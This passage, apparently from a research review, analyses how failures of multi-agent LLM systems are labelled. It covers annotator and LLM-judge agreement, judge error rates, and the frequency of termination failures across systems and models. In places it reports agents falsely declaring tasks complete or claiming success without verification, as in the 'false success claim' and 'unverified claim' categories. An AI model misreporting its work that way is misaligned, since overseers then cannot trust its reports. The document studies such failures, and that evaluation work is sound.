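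Researchers in other fields do report agreement label by label. *MIST* (2022), a collection of modal verbs such as "may" and "must" in scientific texts, gives a separate kappa for each label that the annotators used at least six times with a given verb. Agreement was often high but lower for infrequent labels. Some annotators also overused or underused certain labels. The same could easily happen with step repetition if one annotator is quicker to call a repeat unnecessary.

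Another response to rare labels is to use a different statistic. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026), two people made 995 pairs of yes/no judgments about models of how users carry out tasks. They agreed on 85%, which gave a kappa of only 0.48 but a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but takes chance agreement to be

p_e = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the average rate at which the two annotators say "present". When nearly all the answers are the same, this is close to zero, so AC1 stays high.

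AC1 overstates agreement on rare failure modes. If one annotator marks five of 70 decisions and the other marks none, kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.92. For each mode, the number of marks each annotator made and the number they shared would be more informative.

### Annotators who wrote the definitions

The three MAST annotators had revised the definitions together, so they may have agreed because of shared understandings that the written definitions leave out. Someone with only the written definitions might apply them differently.

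Because rounds two and three used new trajectories, the annotators could not have agreed by remembering earlier answers. But they may still have agreed because they learned during the discussions what their colleagues meant by an "unnecessary" step. Testing the written definitions themselves would require annotators who didn't help write them.

Other groups provide some evidence, though none of it is a clean test. *Aegis*, a 2025 data set of deliberately inserted errors (not the study of failed subtasks with the same name), uses MAST's fourteen modes. Three experts who labelled a sample reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of the statistic for more than two annotators) of 0.85. So other people can apply the modes consistently, at least to errors inserted to fit a definition. Errors that arise naturally are probably harder to classify.

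*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) condensed MAST into four broad categories and applied them to 536 naturally failed runs. After practising on examples, three annotators labelled each run independently. Fleiss' kappa for the main category was 0.62. Choosing one main category is harder than answering yes or no for each, so this doesn't show that MAST's own kappa would have fallen to 0.62 with new annotators.

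Annotators can also agree on where a run went wrong but not on the type of error. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of critical errors in long runs, three people labelled failed customer-service runs from τ²-Bench. Their kappa was 0.91 for the critical step, but for the error category it was only "fair", which means 0.21 to 0.40 on Landis and Koch's scale.

These results suggest that agreement among new readers using MAST on ordinary runs would be lower than 0.88, but don't show how much lower.

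### Failures that leave evidence

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger agreement study. Its collection, AutoResearchEval, has 800 runs in which agents carried a scientific project from first idea to written report. The researchers built a list of 45 failure patterns in much the same way as the MAST team. Three experts then labelled a sample of 50 runs, revising the list over five rounds, and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the last round.

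If the last round covered all 50 runs, each pair of experts made 2,250 decisions. The AI judge that labelled the full collection also found failures often, with about 16 of the 45 patterns in an average run. At that rate, changing two decisions would move kappa by only about 0.002. But Fei and colleagues don't specify whether the experts labelled new runs in each round or relabelled the same 50. If they relabelled the same runs, their earlier discussions could account for part of the agreement.

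The experts agreed more on some types of failure than on others. A failure that leaves concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the final report, is easier to agree on than one that requires a judgment about the agent's reasoning. Fei and colleagues therefore treat their results for the "Cognitive Depth & Adaptability" group of patterns as less certain.

They don't publish a kappa for each group. The nearest available numbers come from the AI judge, which records each pattern as either established or "partial", meaning that it raised the failure but qualified it. Adding up the published counts gives:

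| Group | Established | Partial | Partial as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding & Faithfulness | 3,944 | 846 | 18% |
| Scientific Integrity & Alignment | 4,256 | 1,029 | 19% |
| Cognitive Depth & Adaptability | 3,510 | 1,781 | 34% |
| Engineering Robustness | 1,002 | 856 | 46% |

The first and third rows fit the explanation about artefacts. The last row doesn't, because Fei and colleagues expect people to judge engineering failures, such as crashes and broken files, reliably. "Partial" may often mean that a failure was minor rather than hard to recognise, so these counts are a poor substitute for measuring human agreement on each failure type.

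Premature termination is in the less certain group, with 129 established cases and 108 partial ones. The evidence is very clear in some cases, even though the list's definition, giving up at the first sign of difficulty, sounds like a judgment about the agent's attitude. In one run, the agent wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and was "Ready for your next instruction", and left its results file empty.

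In two other runs, the agent started a long job in the background and ended its turn before the job had finished. One has the label "environment interaction failure" and the other "engineering delivery failure". An annotator using MAST would probably mark premature termination in all three. The AutoResearch scheme allows at most one pattern per issue, so two people can agree that an agent stopped too soon and still choose different labels, which is more likely with a longer list of patterns.

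### How disagreements become final labels

Researchers usually publish one set of labels, so they need a rule for cases where the annotators differ. The rule can change the results a great deal. Suppose three annotators look for step repetition in 20 runs. All three mark it in four runs, exactly two in three, only one in five, and none in the other eight. The published count is then four runs if the rule requires all three annotators to agree, seven if it requires a majority, and 12 if one annotator is enough.

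| Rule | Runs with step repetition |
|---|---|
| All three must agree | 4 (20%) |
| Majority vote | 7 (35%) |
| Union of labels (one mark is enough) | 12 (60%) |
| Discussion | Usually between 4 and 12 |
| A fourth reader decides | Anything from 0 to 20 |

The MAST team settled disagreements by discussion. An annotator who finds a repeated search deep in a log can show it to the others, so a failure that only one person noticed can still be labelled. But a confident or senior colleague can also talk the others out of a correct label. Discussion can therefore raise or lower the failure count, and the final labels don't show which cases the annotators disagreed on.

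**Majority vote** is easy to reproduce but discards anything that only one annotator noticed. This is a serious drawback with 15,000-line trajectories, where two out of three readers may miss something. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) compares rules for combining people's descriptions of sound recordings. Majority voting produced fewer labels in every category than a statistical method that estimates each annotator's competence. The difference remained after the researchers dropped the 10% of results in which the method had least confidence. They conclude that a minority is sometimes reliable enough to justify a label.

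The choice between voting and discussion doesn't always matter, though. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared both methods for identifying dividing cells in the same images. Discussion among pathologists yielded only 30 more labeled cells than a majority vote with a third expert, a difference of 0.22%. Whether an agent needed to repeat a step seems more open to interpretation, so the choice may matter more there.

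A vote can also produce no majority, for example when three annotators each choose a different critical step. Of its longer, more code-heavy runs, *TRAJDEBUG* keeps only the 86 on which at least two of the three annotators agreed, and reports a kappa of 0.674. Leaving out the runs without a majority makes agreement look better and removes the hardest cases from the data.

Taking the union of the annotators' labels keeps every correct label and every mistaken one. It also makes the count depend on the number of annotators, since each additional person can add labels but not remove any. A study with five annotators would tend to report more step repetition than one with two, even on identical runs.

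Luan and colleagues had a fourth reader who could overrule the first three annotators by adding or removing labels. The final categories differ from the union of the first three annotators' labels in 113 of the 536 runs (21%). In *MIST*, the adjudicator's labels matched the majority vote exactly in only 62.2% of cases. The final counts therefore depend heavily on one person's threshold for applying a label, and a kappa for the first three annotators doesn't measure how consistent that person is.

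### Agreement on a model's draft

To save time, many researchers have a language model draft the labels and ask people to correct them. *Failure as a Process*, for example, reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for pairs of annotators who worked from a model's draft. In *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, annotators could see the model's proposed labels while they worked.

A shared draft can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. If two people working from a blank form each marked 15 of the 70 decisions and shared ten of those marks, their kappa would be 0.58. If they both started from the same draft with 15 marks, and each removed a different mark and changed nothing else, their kappa would be 0.91, mostly because they had kept the same draft.

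Agreement on whether to accept a draft label is a different measure. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that trace faults in online services, two reviewers independently accepted or rejected 180 draft failure labels. They agreed on 97.2%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 because they accepted nearly every label. These figures are consistent with both reviewers rejecting the same three labels and disagreeing about five others. A senior author then settled the disagreements, and 172 of the drafts (95.6%) survived, so the senior author apparently rejected all five disputed labels. With so few rejections, neither the high percentage nor the low kappa is strong evidence about the reviewers' reliability.

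Annotators who only accept or reject existing labels also can't identify failures missing from the draft labels. In *MASIF* (2026), a model labelled what the paper calls implicit failures in 1,828 multi-agent runs, and two people independently checked 45 of those runs. They found 21 failures that the model had missed, only five of which both people found.

If both people found about the same number, each found about 13. The standard method for estimating a total from two overlapping searches then gives 13 × 13 / 5, or about 34 missed failures, including about 13 that neither person found. The true number could well be higher, because the method assumes that the searches are independent, and a failure that one person overlooks is probably hard for the other to see too.

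Researchers can avoid much of this by having people label some of the runs before they see the draft. Pitre and colleagues similarly had their annotators describe what had gone wrong in each debate before seeing its labels. This approach takes longer, but it lets researchers measure whether people find the same failures on their own.

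## How accurately do language models apply the labels?

A language model assigned nearly all the labels in MAST-Data, so the published frequency of each failure depends mostly on how accurately that model labels trajectories. The model did fairly well in a small 2025 test. Later studies with harder tests report lower accuracy, and some of the weakest results concern how a run ends.

### The MAST judge

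Cemri and colleagues built their judge from OpenAI's o1 model and a long prompt containing the trajectory, the definitions of the fourteen modes and a few examples already labelled by people. The model marks each mode as present or absent and gives a reason. The Python package agentdash makes the same judge available to developers, and also returns a summary of the run, a verdict on whether the agents completed the task, and the number of failures. In its three-line demonstration run, one agent asks for the sum of 1 and 1, another answers 3, and the first thanks it and declares the task complete.

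Labelling a run costs about $1.80 on average, ranging from $0.37 for AppWorld to $4.14 for OpenManus, and depends heavily on the length of the trajectory. At these prices, labelling the whole collection would have cost roughly $2,900. Human annotators would have cost far more, since the MAST annotators spent about 40 minutes per run just settling disagreements.

Cemri and colleagues tested the judge with and without the labelled examples, on runs that experts had also labelled:

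| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Newer models have overtaken o1, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a judge could perform today. They are still the best available evidence of the quality of the labels in MAST-Data.

### How small the test was

The test runs came from the human agreement rounds, and there were probably five or ten of them. The scores themselves give a better idea of the size of the test. Let π be the fraction of decisions that the experts marked "present". With a recall of 0.77, the judge missed 0.23π. With a precision of 0.833, its false marks came to 0.77π × (1/0.833 − 1) = 0.154π. An accuracy of 94% means that the two kinds of error add up to 6% of all decisions:

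0.23π + 0.154π = 0.06, so π ≈ 0.156

The experts therefore marked a failure as present in about 16% of the decisions. The judge's false-positive rate, the fraction of absent failures it marked as present, was nearly 3% (0.154 × 0.156 / 0.844 ≈ 0.028).

Very few sets of whole numbers produce all of these scores. This one does:

| | Experts: present | Experts: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: present** | 10 | 2 |
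| **Judge: absent** | 3 | 70 |

The counts in the table add up to 85 decisions, which would match five runs labeled for 17 modes, and the released human labels do include rounds with 17 modes. Six runs labeled for the final 14 modes would give 84 decisions and fit equally well. Ten runs with 17 modes would double every number in the table. The counts are reconstructed, but any test that fits the scores has to be small.

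On this reconstruction, the judge without examples found 8 of the 13 failures and added 4 false positives. This fits every published score except precision, which would be 0.67 instead of 0.68. Adding examples improved only four of the 85 decisions, which raised kappa from 0.58 to 0.77. The judge with examples found 10 of the 13 failures, which gives a 95% interval for recall of about 50% to 92%. The interval for its false-positive rate is about 1% to 10%.

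Cemri and colleagues give no separate judge score for OpenManus and Magentic-One, the two systems they added later.

### From true rates to measured rates

A judge with these error rates makes rare failures look more common and common failures look rarer. Let p be the true fraction of runs with a failure mode, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The fraction of runs that the judge marks is

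m = r·p + f·(1 − p)

Here is the result if r = 0.77 and f = 0.028 for every mode:

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 39.9% |
| 90% | 69.6% |

At a true rate of 2%, false marks outnumber correct ones, and the measured rate is about double the true rate. At a true rate of about 11%, false marks and missed cases are equal in number, so the measured rate matches the true one. At 50%, missed cases far outnumber false marks, and the measured rate is too low.

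Measured differences between systems also shrink. If 10% of one system's runs and 50% of another's end too early, the measured gap is about 30 percentage points instead of 40. Small error rates also add up because the judge makes fourteen decisions per run. If its false marks were independent, about a third of flawless runs would get at least one failure label. This may explain some of the failures the judge found in successful runs.

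Anyone who knows r and f can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

A measured rate of 40% implies a true rate of (0.40 − 0.028) / 0.742 ≈ 50%. But this estimate depends on how accurate the error rates used to calculate it are. The same measurement would imply a true rate of 79% if recall were 0.50, the bottom of the interval, and 42% if recall were 0.92.

### Why one correction doesn't fit every mode

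The judge's counts show that its error rates differ between failure modes. It marked step repetition in 96 of the 100 ChatDev runs on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the correction raises that 96% to 126%, which is impossible. Even if every run contained a repeated step, a judge with a recall of 0.77 would have marked only about 77 of them.

Either the judge catches nearly all step repetition in these runs, in which case repetition would be almost universal, or it marks nearly every run whether or not an agent repeated a step, in which case repetition could be rare. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the published scores.

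By contrast, the judge marked information withholding in only 2 of the 400 runs on open models (Qwen and CodeLlama). A false-positive rate of 2.8% would have produced about 11 marks even if no agent had withheld anything, so the rate for this mode must be much lower than average, at least on these runs.

A language model can also mistake one failure mode for another. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between individual modes and warn that an automated judge may confuse modes with similar symptoms. For example, an agent may lack a piece of information because another agent withheld it, or because the first agent ignored it or lost it from its history. If the judge picks the wrong cause, it marks a mode that didn't occur and misses the one that did. The correlations don't prove that this happened, since one failure can also lead to another. But a judge that often confused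 two modes, or marked both in ambiguous cases, could produce such a correlation by itself.

For the termination categories, inconsistent labels are most likely when an agent loops until it reaches a limit. Depending on the examples it is given, a judge model may label the loop as repetition, unawareness of termination conditions, or both.

The proper solution is to measure recall and the false-positive rate separately for each failure mode. To estimate a recall of about 0.77 to within ten percentage points, researchers would need around 70 genuine cases. If the mode occurs in one run in ten, they would have to read about 700 randomly chosen runs to find that many.

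### A separate check for each failure mode

Bi and colleagues argue that asking a model to diagnose a whole trajectory in one pass is unreliable, because models lose track of early steps and misread how later ones depend on them. Their tool, AgentScope, works in three stages:

1. It converts the log into a graph, with a node for each step and links for the dependencies between steps. A language model adds notes to each step, including its purpose, the action, any missing information and any signal that the agent is about to stop.
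2. It runs a separate check for each of ten failure modes, using the formal conditions described earlier. Each check gets only the steps and context it needs. The tool keeps every failure it finds as a candidate, together with the evidence.
3. A model reads the candidates alongside the full trajectory and selects the one that best explains the bad outcome.

To test the tool, the researchers needed runs with a known fault. They took successful runs by three agent systems on web research, software and website tasks, and inserted a fault such as a loop or an early stop that made the run fail. After they had checked the results by hand, 303 runs remained, spread roughly evenly over the ten modes. The comparison was a plain judge that read the whole trajectory at once, with the list of failure modes in its prompt. The ranges below cover tests with and without the correct solution to the agent's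 task in the prompt:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge names the right mode | 19–21% | 18–19% |
| AgentScope names the right mode | 42–44% | 45–46% |
| Plain judge names the right step | 2–3% | 2–4% |
| AgentScope names the right step | 28–30% | 30–31% |

The plain judges did only slightly better than chance, since guessing among ten equally common modes would be right about 10% of the time. Neither switching to the newer model nor giving them the solution helped.

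These figures are much lower than the MAST judge's 94% accuracy, but the tasks are very different. The MAST judge answers yes-or-no questions, and a judge that always answered "absent" would have been right about 85% of the time. In the AgentScope test, a method has to choose the one fault that the researchers inserted, so it can't get credit for the "absent" answers that make up most of a MAST score.

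This test can also mark a judge wrong for a correct observation. Successful runs often contain harmless repetition, so if the inserted fault is an early stop, a judge may correctly identify a repeated search and get no credit. The researchers used only successful runs to limit this problem, but that can't eliminate it.

AgentScope also had some advantages. The faults came from the same ten modes its checks look for, and the researchers had tuned those checks on invented cases. The scoring rule also counts a run as correct if any mode a method names is right, which favours methods that name several.

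AgentScope's lead was smaller on natural failures. On the 126 AG2 runs in Who&When, when the methods weren't given the solution, AgentScope on GPT-4o found the annotated step in 29% of cases, against 17% for the plain judge. On GPT-5.1, AgentScope and a simpler method that examines one step at a time each found it in 25%. Bi and colleagues attribute the smaller lead mainly to Who&When's focus on first mistakes. Who&When doesn't label failure modes, so it can't be used to test whether AgentScope identifies the right one.

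The paper gives no separate accuracy for premature termination, step loops or termination misses. Roughly 100 of the 303 runs contain one of these faults. AgentScope on GPT-5.1 identified the right failure mode in about 139 runs overall, so its accuracy on termination faults could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Detecting step loops is also slow, because the number of calls to the model grows with the square of the number of stretches to compare. In a sample of 20 runs, this check took about 85 seconds per run, longer than any other check. A complete diagnosis took from 25 seconds for a four-step run to about 750 seconds for a 120-step run.

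### Tuning a judge against two human panels

Shi and colleagues compared a judge with people on natural failures. Two separate panels of three people labelled the same 182 failed runs using 18 failure categories. (The paper's main text mentions two annotators and 200 runs, but the appendix with the full procedure describes the panels.) A run's final labels included every category that any of the six people had marked.

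The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the task, the grader's code and output, a reference solution and the whole trajectory, then chose up to three categories from a list of twelve. The researchers rewrote the category definitions over 14 rounds to bring its answers closer to the human labels. Cohen's kappa, pooled over all runs and categories, was 0.51 between the judge and the human labels and 0.66 between the two human panels.

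The two figures don't measure quite the same thing:

- **Categories.** The human figure covers all 18 categories, while the judge used only the twelve on which the panels had agreed reasonably well. Agreement between people on those twelve was probably higher than 0.66, which would make the real gap wider.
- **Reference labels.** The researchers compared the judge with the combined labels of six people, which include everything that only one person had noticed. This penalises a cautious judge, and the panels didn't face the same test.
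- **Tuning.** The researchers tuned the definitions on the same 182 runs that they used for the final score. On new runs, the judge would probably do worse.

The judge's average kappa was 0.61 on the six categories where it did best, compared with 0.71 for the panels. Shi and colleagues describe this as human-level quality. That seems generous, because 0.61 is clearly lower and they chose these categories because the judge scored well on them.

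The paper also shows that a judge's errors can vary widely between categories. Gemini applied "unverified claim", the label for agents that declare success without a proper check, about a tenth as often as it should have. Correcting for the average error would still leave that category badly underestimated.

Rewriting the definition of one category often changed the count for another. When the researchers tightened "false success claim", cases moved into "unverified claim". Longer instructions could also reduce agreement. The judge reached a kappa of 0.48 with a short definition of "agent timeout". With a longer definition that gave timeouts priority over other categories, it never chose the category, and kappa fell to 0.

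Most of the categories that describe endings did badly. "Premature termination" here means that an agent announces its next action but the run ends before it acts. One panel never used the label, probably because "plan over implementation" has almost the same definition, so the researchers dropped it. "Plan over implementation" stayed on the judge's list, but the judge's kappa was below 0.5 for that category, "agent timeout" and "false success claim". The main results group all three under "Others". The list has no category for repeated steps or for agents that continue after finishing.

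Shi and colleagues also tried asking about each category in a separate call, as AgentScope does, but this worked worse than one prompt with the whole list. They argue that a model asked about one category at a time can keep answering "no match", while comparing the categories forces it to choose a category. This doesn't necessarily contradict the AgentScope result, because AgentScope also gives each check selected steps with notes and compares the candidates in a final stage.

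### When judges disagree with each other

Many researchers have no human labels to test against and compare several models instead. *MAESTRO* (2026), a toolkit for testing multi-agent systems, gave three models the same final responses, correct answers and definitions. The models often agreed on whether a run had broadly succeeded but disagreed on the type of failure. In one run, the system apologised and said its tools couldn't identify the country of a member of a regional parliament. The open model gpt-oss-120b classified this as an empty answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a wrong fact.

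The same study describes an error that directly affects termination labels. In some runs, one agent found the correct answer, but another kept rejecting it until time ran out. A check during the run recorded a failure because the task had never ended properly, but a judge that read the record afterwards could find the right answer in it and call the run a success. Such a run is a good candidate for the label "unawareness of termination conditions", and a judge is less likely to miss the failure if the harness also supplies the stop reason.

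Judges can disagree widely even when people agree. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies errors in the reasoning of compressed language models, so its data are single answers instead of agent runs. Two people labelling the answers reached a kappa of 0.906. Two language-model judges agreed on 71.3% of 600 answers, with very large differences between categories:

| Category | Agreement between judges |
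|---|---|
| No failure | 90.3% |
| Hollow convergence | 82.2% |
| Shortcut collapse | 80.6% |
| Premise hijacking | 38.8% |
| Overcounting | 7.7% |
| Confidence snowballing | 0% |

"Overcounting" means that a model keeps calculating unnecessarily after reaching the right answer. It is the closest category here to unawareness of termination conditions. The last two categories contain few answers, so their percentages are imprecise, but the judges agreed on almost none of those answers. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* suggests that judges do well on failures with obvious structural signs and badly on subtle ones. A judge has to establish when the necessary work was complete before it can recognise unnecessary work.

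Sometimes one model is stricter than another. Shi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash audit the quality of 74 benchmark tasks. Opus accepted five tasks that Gemini didn't, and the models agreed on whether to accept the rest. If models differ in the same way when labeling failures, two studies of identical agents could report different failure rates because they used different models as judges.

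*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, reports a higher figure for MAST labels. It applied the fourteen modes to more than 1,600 failed runs and found 87.5% exact agreement on each run's primary label. It cites the MAST judge's scores for comparison, but those come from yes-or-no decisions on every mode. Two modes, ignored input from another agent and incorrect verification, dominated these runs. If each had 40% of the primary labels, two labellers would agree on about a third of the runs by chance, and 87.5% would correspond to a kappa of around 0.8. This would be a good result for those two modes, but little evidence of how accurately models apply the termination categories.

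### Why agreement between models is not accuracy

Several models can agree on a wrong answer. This matters for Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, who used a vote between models to produce training data for a tool that locates the origin of a failure. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each read 1,496 failed runs and named the step that had caused the failure. They voted only on the step, not on the type of failure:

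| Result of the vote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All valid answers named the same step | 766 | 51% |
| Two of three named the same step | 346 | 23% |
| Sent to people for review | 384 | 26% |

The failed runs averaged about 26 steps, so models choosing a step at random would almost never have agreed unanimously. Something in the trajectories clearly influenced their choices, but their agreement doesn't show that it caused the failures.

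If the three models made independent mistakes, unanimous agreement would be strong evidence. Suppose each model picks the right step in 80% of runs and no two models ever pick the same wrong step. All three would then agree in 0.8³ = 51% of runs, exactly as observed. But exactly two would agree in 38% of runs and none in 10%, compared with the actual 23% and 26%. The real votes are more polarised. The models seem to find the same runs easy and the same runs hard, so their mistakes are probably not independent either. (Some of the unanimous votes may also rest on fewer than three valid answers.)

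Models with similar training could easily make the same mistake. In the museum run, all three might choose line 10, where the planner falsely declares the task complete, because it is the most visible error. They would then agree unanimously on the wrong label and miss the earlier decision in line 9 to write the file without museum C.

Jin and colleagues sent only the 384 unresolved runs to people, so the models' vote alone decided the labels of the other 1,112. Reviewers could label a random sample of those runs, without seeing the models' choice, to measure how often the majority was right. They should sample the 766 unanimous runs separately, because disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they all share.

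## How common is each termination category?

In the full MAST-Data collection, step repetition makes up 15.7% of all labels, unawareness of termination conditions 12.4% and premature termination 6.2%. Together they account for about a third. These shares changed considerably as the collection grew, but they differ much more between systems. With the same model, unawareness of termination conditions appeared in 94% of one system's runs and 3% of another's.

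### The shares in three versions

Cemri and colleagues published three sets of figures:

| Share of labels | 151 runs | About 200 runs | 1,642 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 11.5% | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 6.5% | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| Premature termination | 8.6% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| All three | 26.7% | 34.8% | 34.3% |

*Maat* (2026), which presents software for checking the work that agents hand to each other, leaves out the frequencies of individual MAST modes because they differ between revisions.

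The trend looks different when the shares are converted to rates per run. All fourteen percentages in the 151-run version fit whole numbers of labels out of 382, and those in the 200-run version fit a total of 601. (The 151-run figures also add up to the group totals that Cemri and colleagues printed, 37.17% for system design and 31.41% for task verification.) A run can have each label only once, so dividing the number of labels by the number of runs gives the rate:

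| | 151 runs | About 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 44 labels, 29% of runs | 103 labels, about 50% of runs |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 25 labels, 17% of runs | 59 labels, about 29% of runs |
| Premature termination | 33 labels, 22% of runs | 47 labels, about 23% of runs |

Premature termination was therefore about as common per run in both versions. Its share fell because the average run had 3.0 labels instead of 2.5.

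Some of the rise in step repetition probably came from OpenManus, one of the two systems the team added for the 200-run version. But "ignored other agent's input" fell from at least six labels in the 151-run version to only one in the later version. Adding runs can't lower a count, so the team must have relabelled or replaced some of the original runs. It also changed its programming tasks from a set of 32 to a set of 30, and ChatDev's success rate rose from 25% to 33%.

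The changing mix of systems fits the later shift better. AppWorld, where premature termination is a particular problem, fell from roughly 15% of the runs to 2%. Meanwhile, the team added 400 runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT on open models, which have 270 unawareness labels. If the average run in MAST-Data has about three labels, unawareness would make up roughly 11% of labels without these runs, so they would account for about half of its rise from 9.8% to 12.4%. The rest is hard to trace because the paper has no table of counts by mode for AG2, the largest system in the collection.

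### ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same models

The 400 open-model runs are the most informative part of the data, because they allow a comparison of two systems on the same models. Each column in this table covers 100 runs:

| Runs with the label | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | ChatDev, CodeLlama-7B | MetaGPT, CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
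| Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| *Labels of all fourteen modes* | *293* | *213* | *801* | *580* |

On Qwen, ChatDev rarely stopped too early and MetaGPT rarely failed to stop. With 100 runs in each group, these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The way each system ends its work could explain them.

A ChatDev subtask ends only when one of its two agents writes an agreed signal. If the program is finished but neither agent writes the signal, they keep talking and will probably repeat themselves, since there is nothing left to do. One missing signal can therefore produce two labels, step repetition and unawareness. At least 90 of the 100 ChatDev runs on Qwen must have both labels, because 96 have one and 94 have the other. ChatDev also encourages one agent in each pair to ask for details over several turns before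 it answers, which makes the conversations longer.

MetaGPT's roles pass work along in a fixed order, so the agents have fewer chances to miss a signal. But a fixed sequence can also move on when a part is unfinished, and end after the last role even if the program doesn't meet the requirements. This would explain the 47 premature terminations, and would help explain why the judge marked missing or incomplete verification in 51 MetaGPT runs but only 16 ChatDev runs.

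Cemri and colleagues didn't swap the two systems' stop rules to test this explanation. They also found the same pattern at the level of groups on GPT-4o, with more system design failures in ChatDev and more verification failures in MetaGPT. They suggest that MetaGPT's written procedures keep agents to their instructions, while ChatDev's separate review and testing phases catch more errors. That may also be true, but it doesn't explain why ChatDev's agents failed to stop in nearly every run on Qwen.

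The model also affects the counts. With CodeLlama-7B, which is much smaller than the Qwen model, MetaGPT's count for unawareness rose from 3 to 76. A fixed sequence of roles apparently doesn't help much if the model can't finish its own part cleanly. The difference in premature termination between the two systems also disappeared (25 and 26 runs). ChatDev runs on CodeLlama averaged eight labels each. So the stop rule seems to shape the failures of a reasonably capable model, while a very weak one fails in most ways under either rule.

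Because CodeLlama's runs have so many labels, they supply 1,381 of the table's 1,887, or 73%. Pooled shares therefore mostly describe CodeLlama, and comparing the two models by share is misleading:

| | Qwen, rate per run | CodeLlama, rate per run | Qwen, share of labels | CodeLlama, share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 66% | 98% | 26% | 14% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 49% | 87% | 19% | 13% |
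| Premature termination | 24% | 26% | 9% | 4% |

CodeLlama repeated steps in nearly every run, but the shares alone make it appear to do so about half as often as Qwen.

### Other systems and tasks

Cemri and colleagues report that premature termination stands out in AppWorld and step repetition in OpenManus, while step repetition and incorrect verification dominate in HyperAgent. Each system's results come from only 30 runs. If half of 30 runs have a label, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 33% to 67%, so only large differences between systems are meaningful. The tasks also differed, with the AppWorld agents using simulated everyday apps and the OpenManus agents answering questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

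A high rate of premature termination may also reflect tight budgets rather than agents that give up easily. Wang and colleagues note that the label can apply when a budget forced the run to stop. With a larger budget, the same agents could get fewer premature termination labels and perhaps more repetition labels.

The figures for step repetition leave out a lot of wasted work. In one AppWorld run, the supervisor and the Spotify agent spent ten rounds retrieving the first ten songs of a playlist one at a time, although a single request could have returned all ten. This isn't step repetition, because they never redid a completed step. Cemri and colleagues often saw this kind of inefficiency, which sometimes raised costs tenfold or more, but they deliberately excluded it from the taxonomy.

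To see how the task affects the results, they kept the system (AG2) and the model (GPT-4o) fixed and changed the benchmark:

| Labels per run | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 1.33 | 0.37 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.60 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 1.19 | 1.21 | 0.67 |

The system design group, which includes step repetition and unawareness of termination conditions, has more than twice as many labels per run on OlympiadBench's competition problems as on GSM's school mathematics. The table gives only group totals, which are upper limits for the individual modes. Premature termination, for example, occurred in at most 37% of the GSM runs and 67% of the OlympiadBench runs. The paper's text describes inter-agent misalignment as much lower on GSM, but the table shows it as highest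 there, so at least one of the two is wrong.

The kind of system can determine which failures are possible. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* includes a close equivalent of premature termination, in which an agent files its result while a request to another party is still outstanding. It has no equivalent of step repetition because its agents don't share a process.

### ITBench runs by newer models

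Sebin and colleagues applied the fourteen modes to 310 ITBench runs by newer models than those in MAST-Data. In ITBench, an agent looks for the cause of a fault in a computer system. Gemini-3-Flash produced 100 of the runs, and Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B produced 105 each. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes for Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Kimi-K2 had the most trouble with stopping. Sebin and colleagues report "+46%" for premature termination and "+43%" for unawareness but don't define the plus sign. It probably means the difference in percentage points between failed and successful runs, because that would explain the "52 percent increase" in incorrect verification they report for Gemini-3-Flash. Jha and colleagues, who studied ITBench runs on the same models, found incorrect verification in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones,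 a difference of 52 points.

On this reading, at least 46% of Kimi-K2's failed runs ended prematurely and at least 43% showed unawareness of termination conditions. Failed runs averaged 4.7 labels each, so premature termination made up nearly 10% of all labels, compared with 6.2% in MAST-Data. The model therefore often stopped too early and also often failed to stop, so a single scale from "quits early" to "never quits" would describe it badly. In an earlier post on the ITBench analysis, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) call confusion about termination "a critical bottleneck" and recommend that ordinary code, rather than the model, decide when the task is finished.

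Step repetition was common in successful runs too. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Jha and colleagues report 86 instances of step repetition for GPT-OSS-120B, although only about 12% of its tool calls duplicated an earlier one.

The reported counts are hard to turn into rates. If the 36 instances reported for Gemini-3-Flash were 59% to 71% of the runs, there would be only 51 to 61 runs, but Sebin and colleagues had 100. The counts and percentages may describe different sets of runs.

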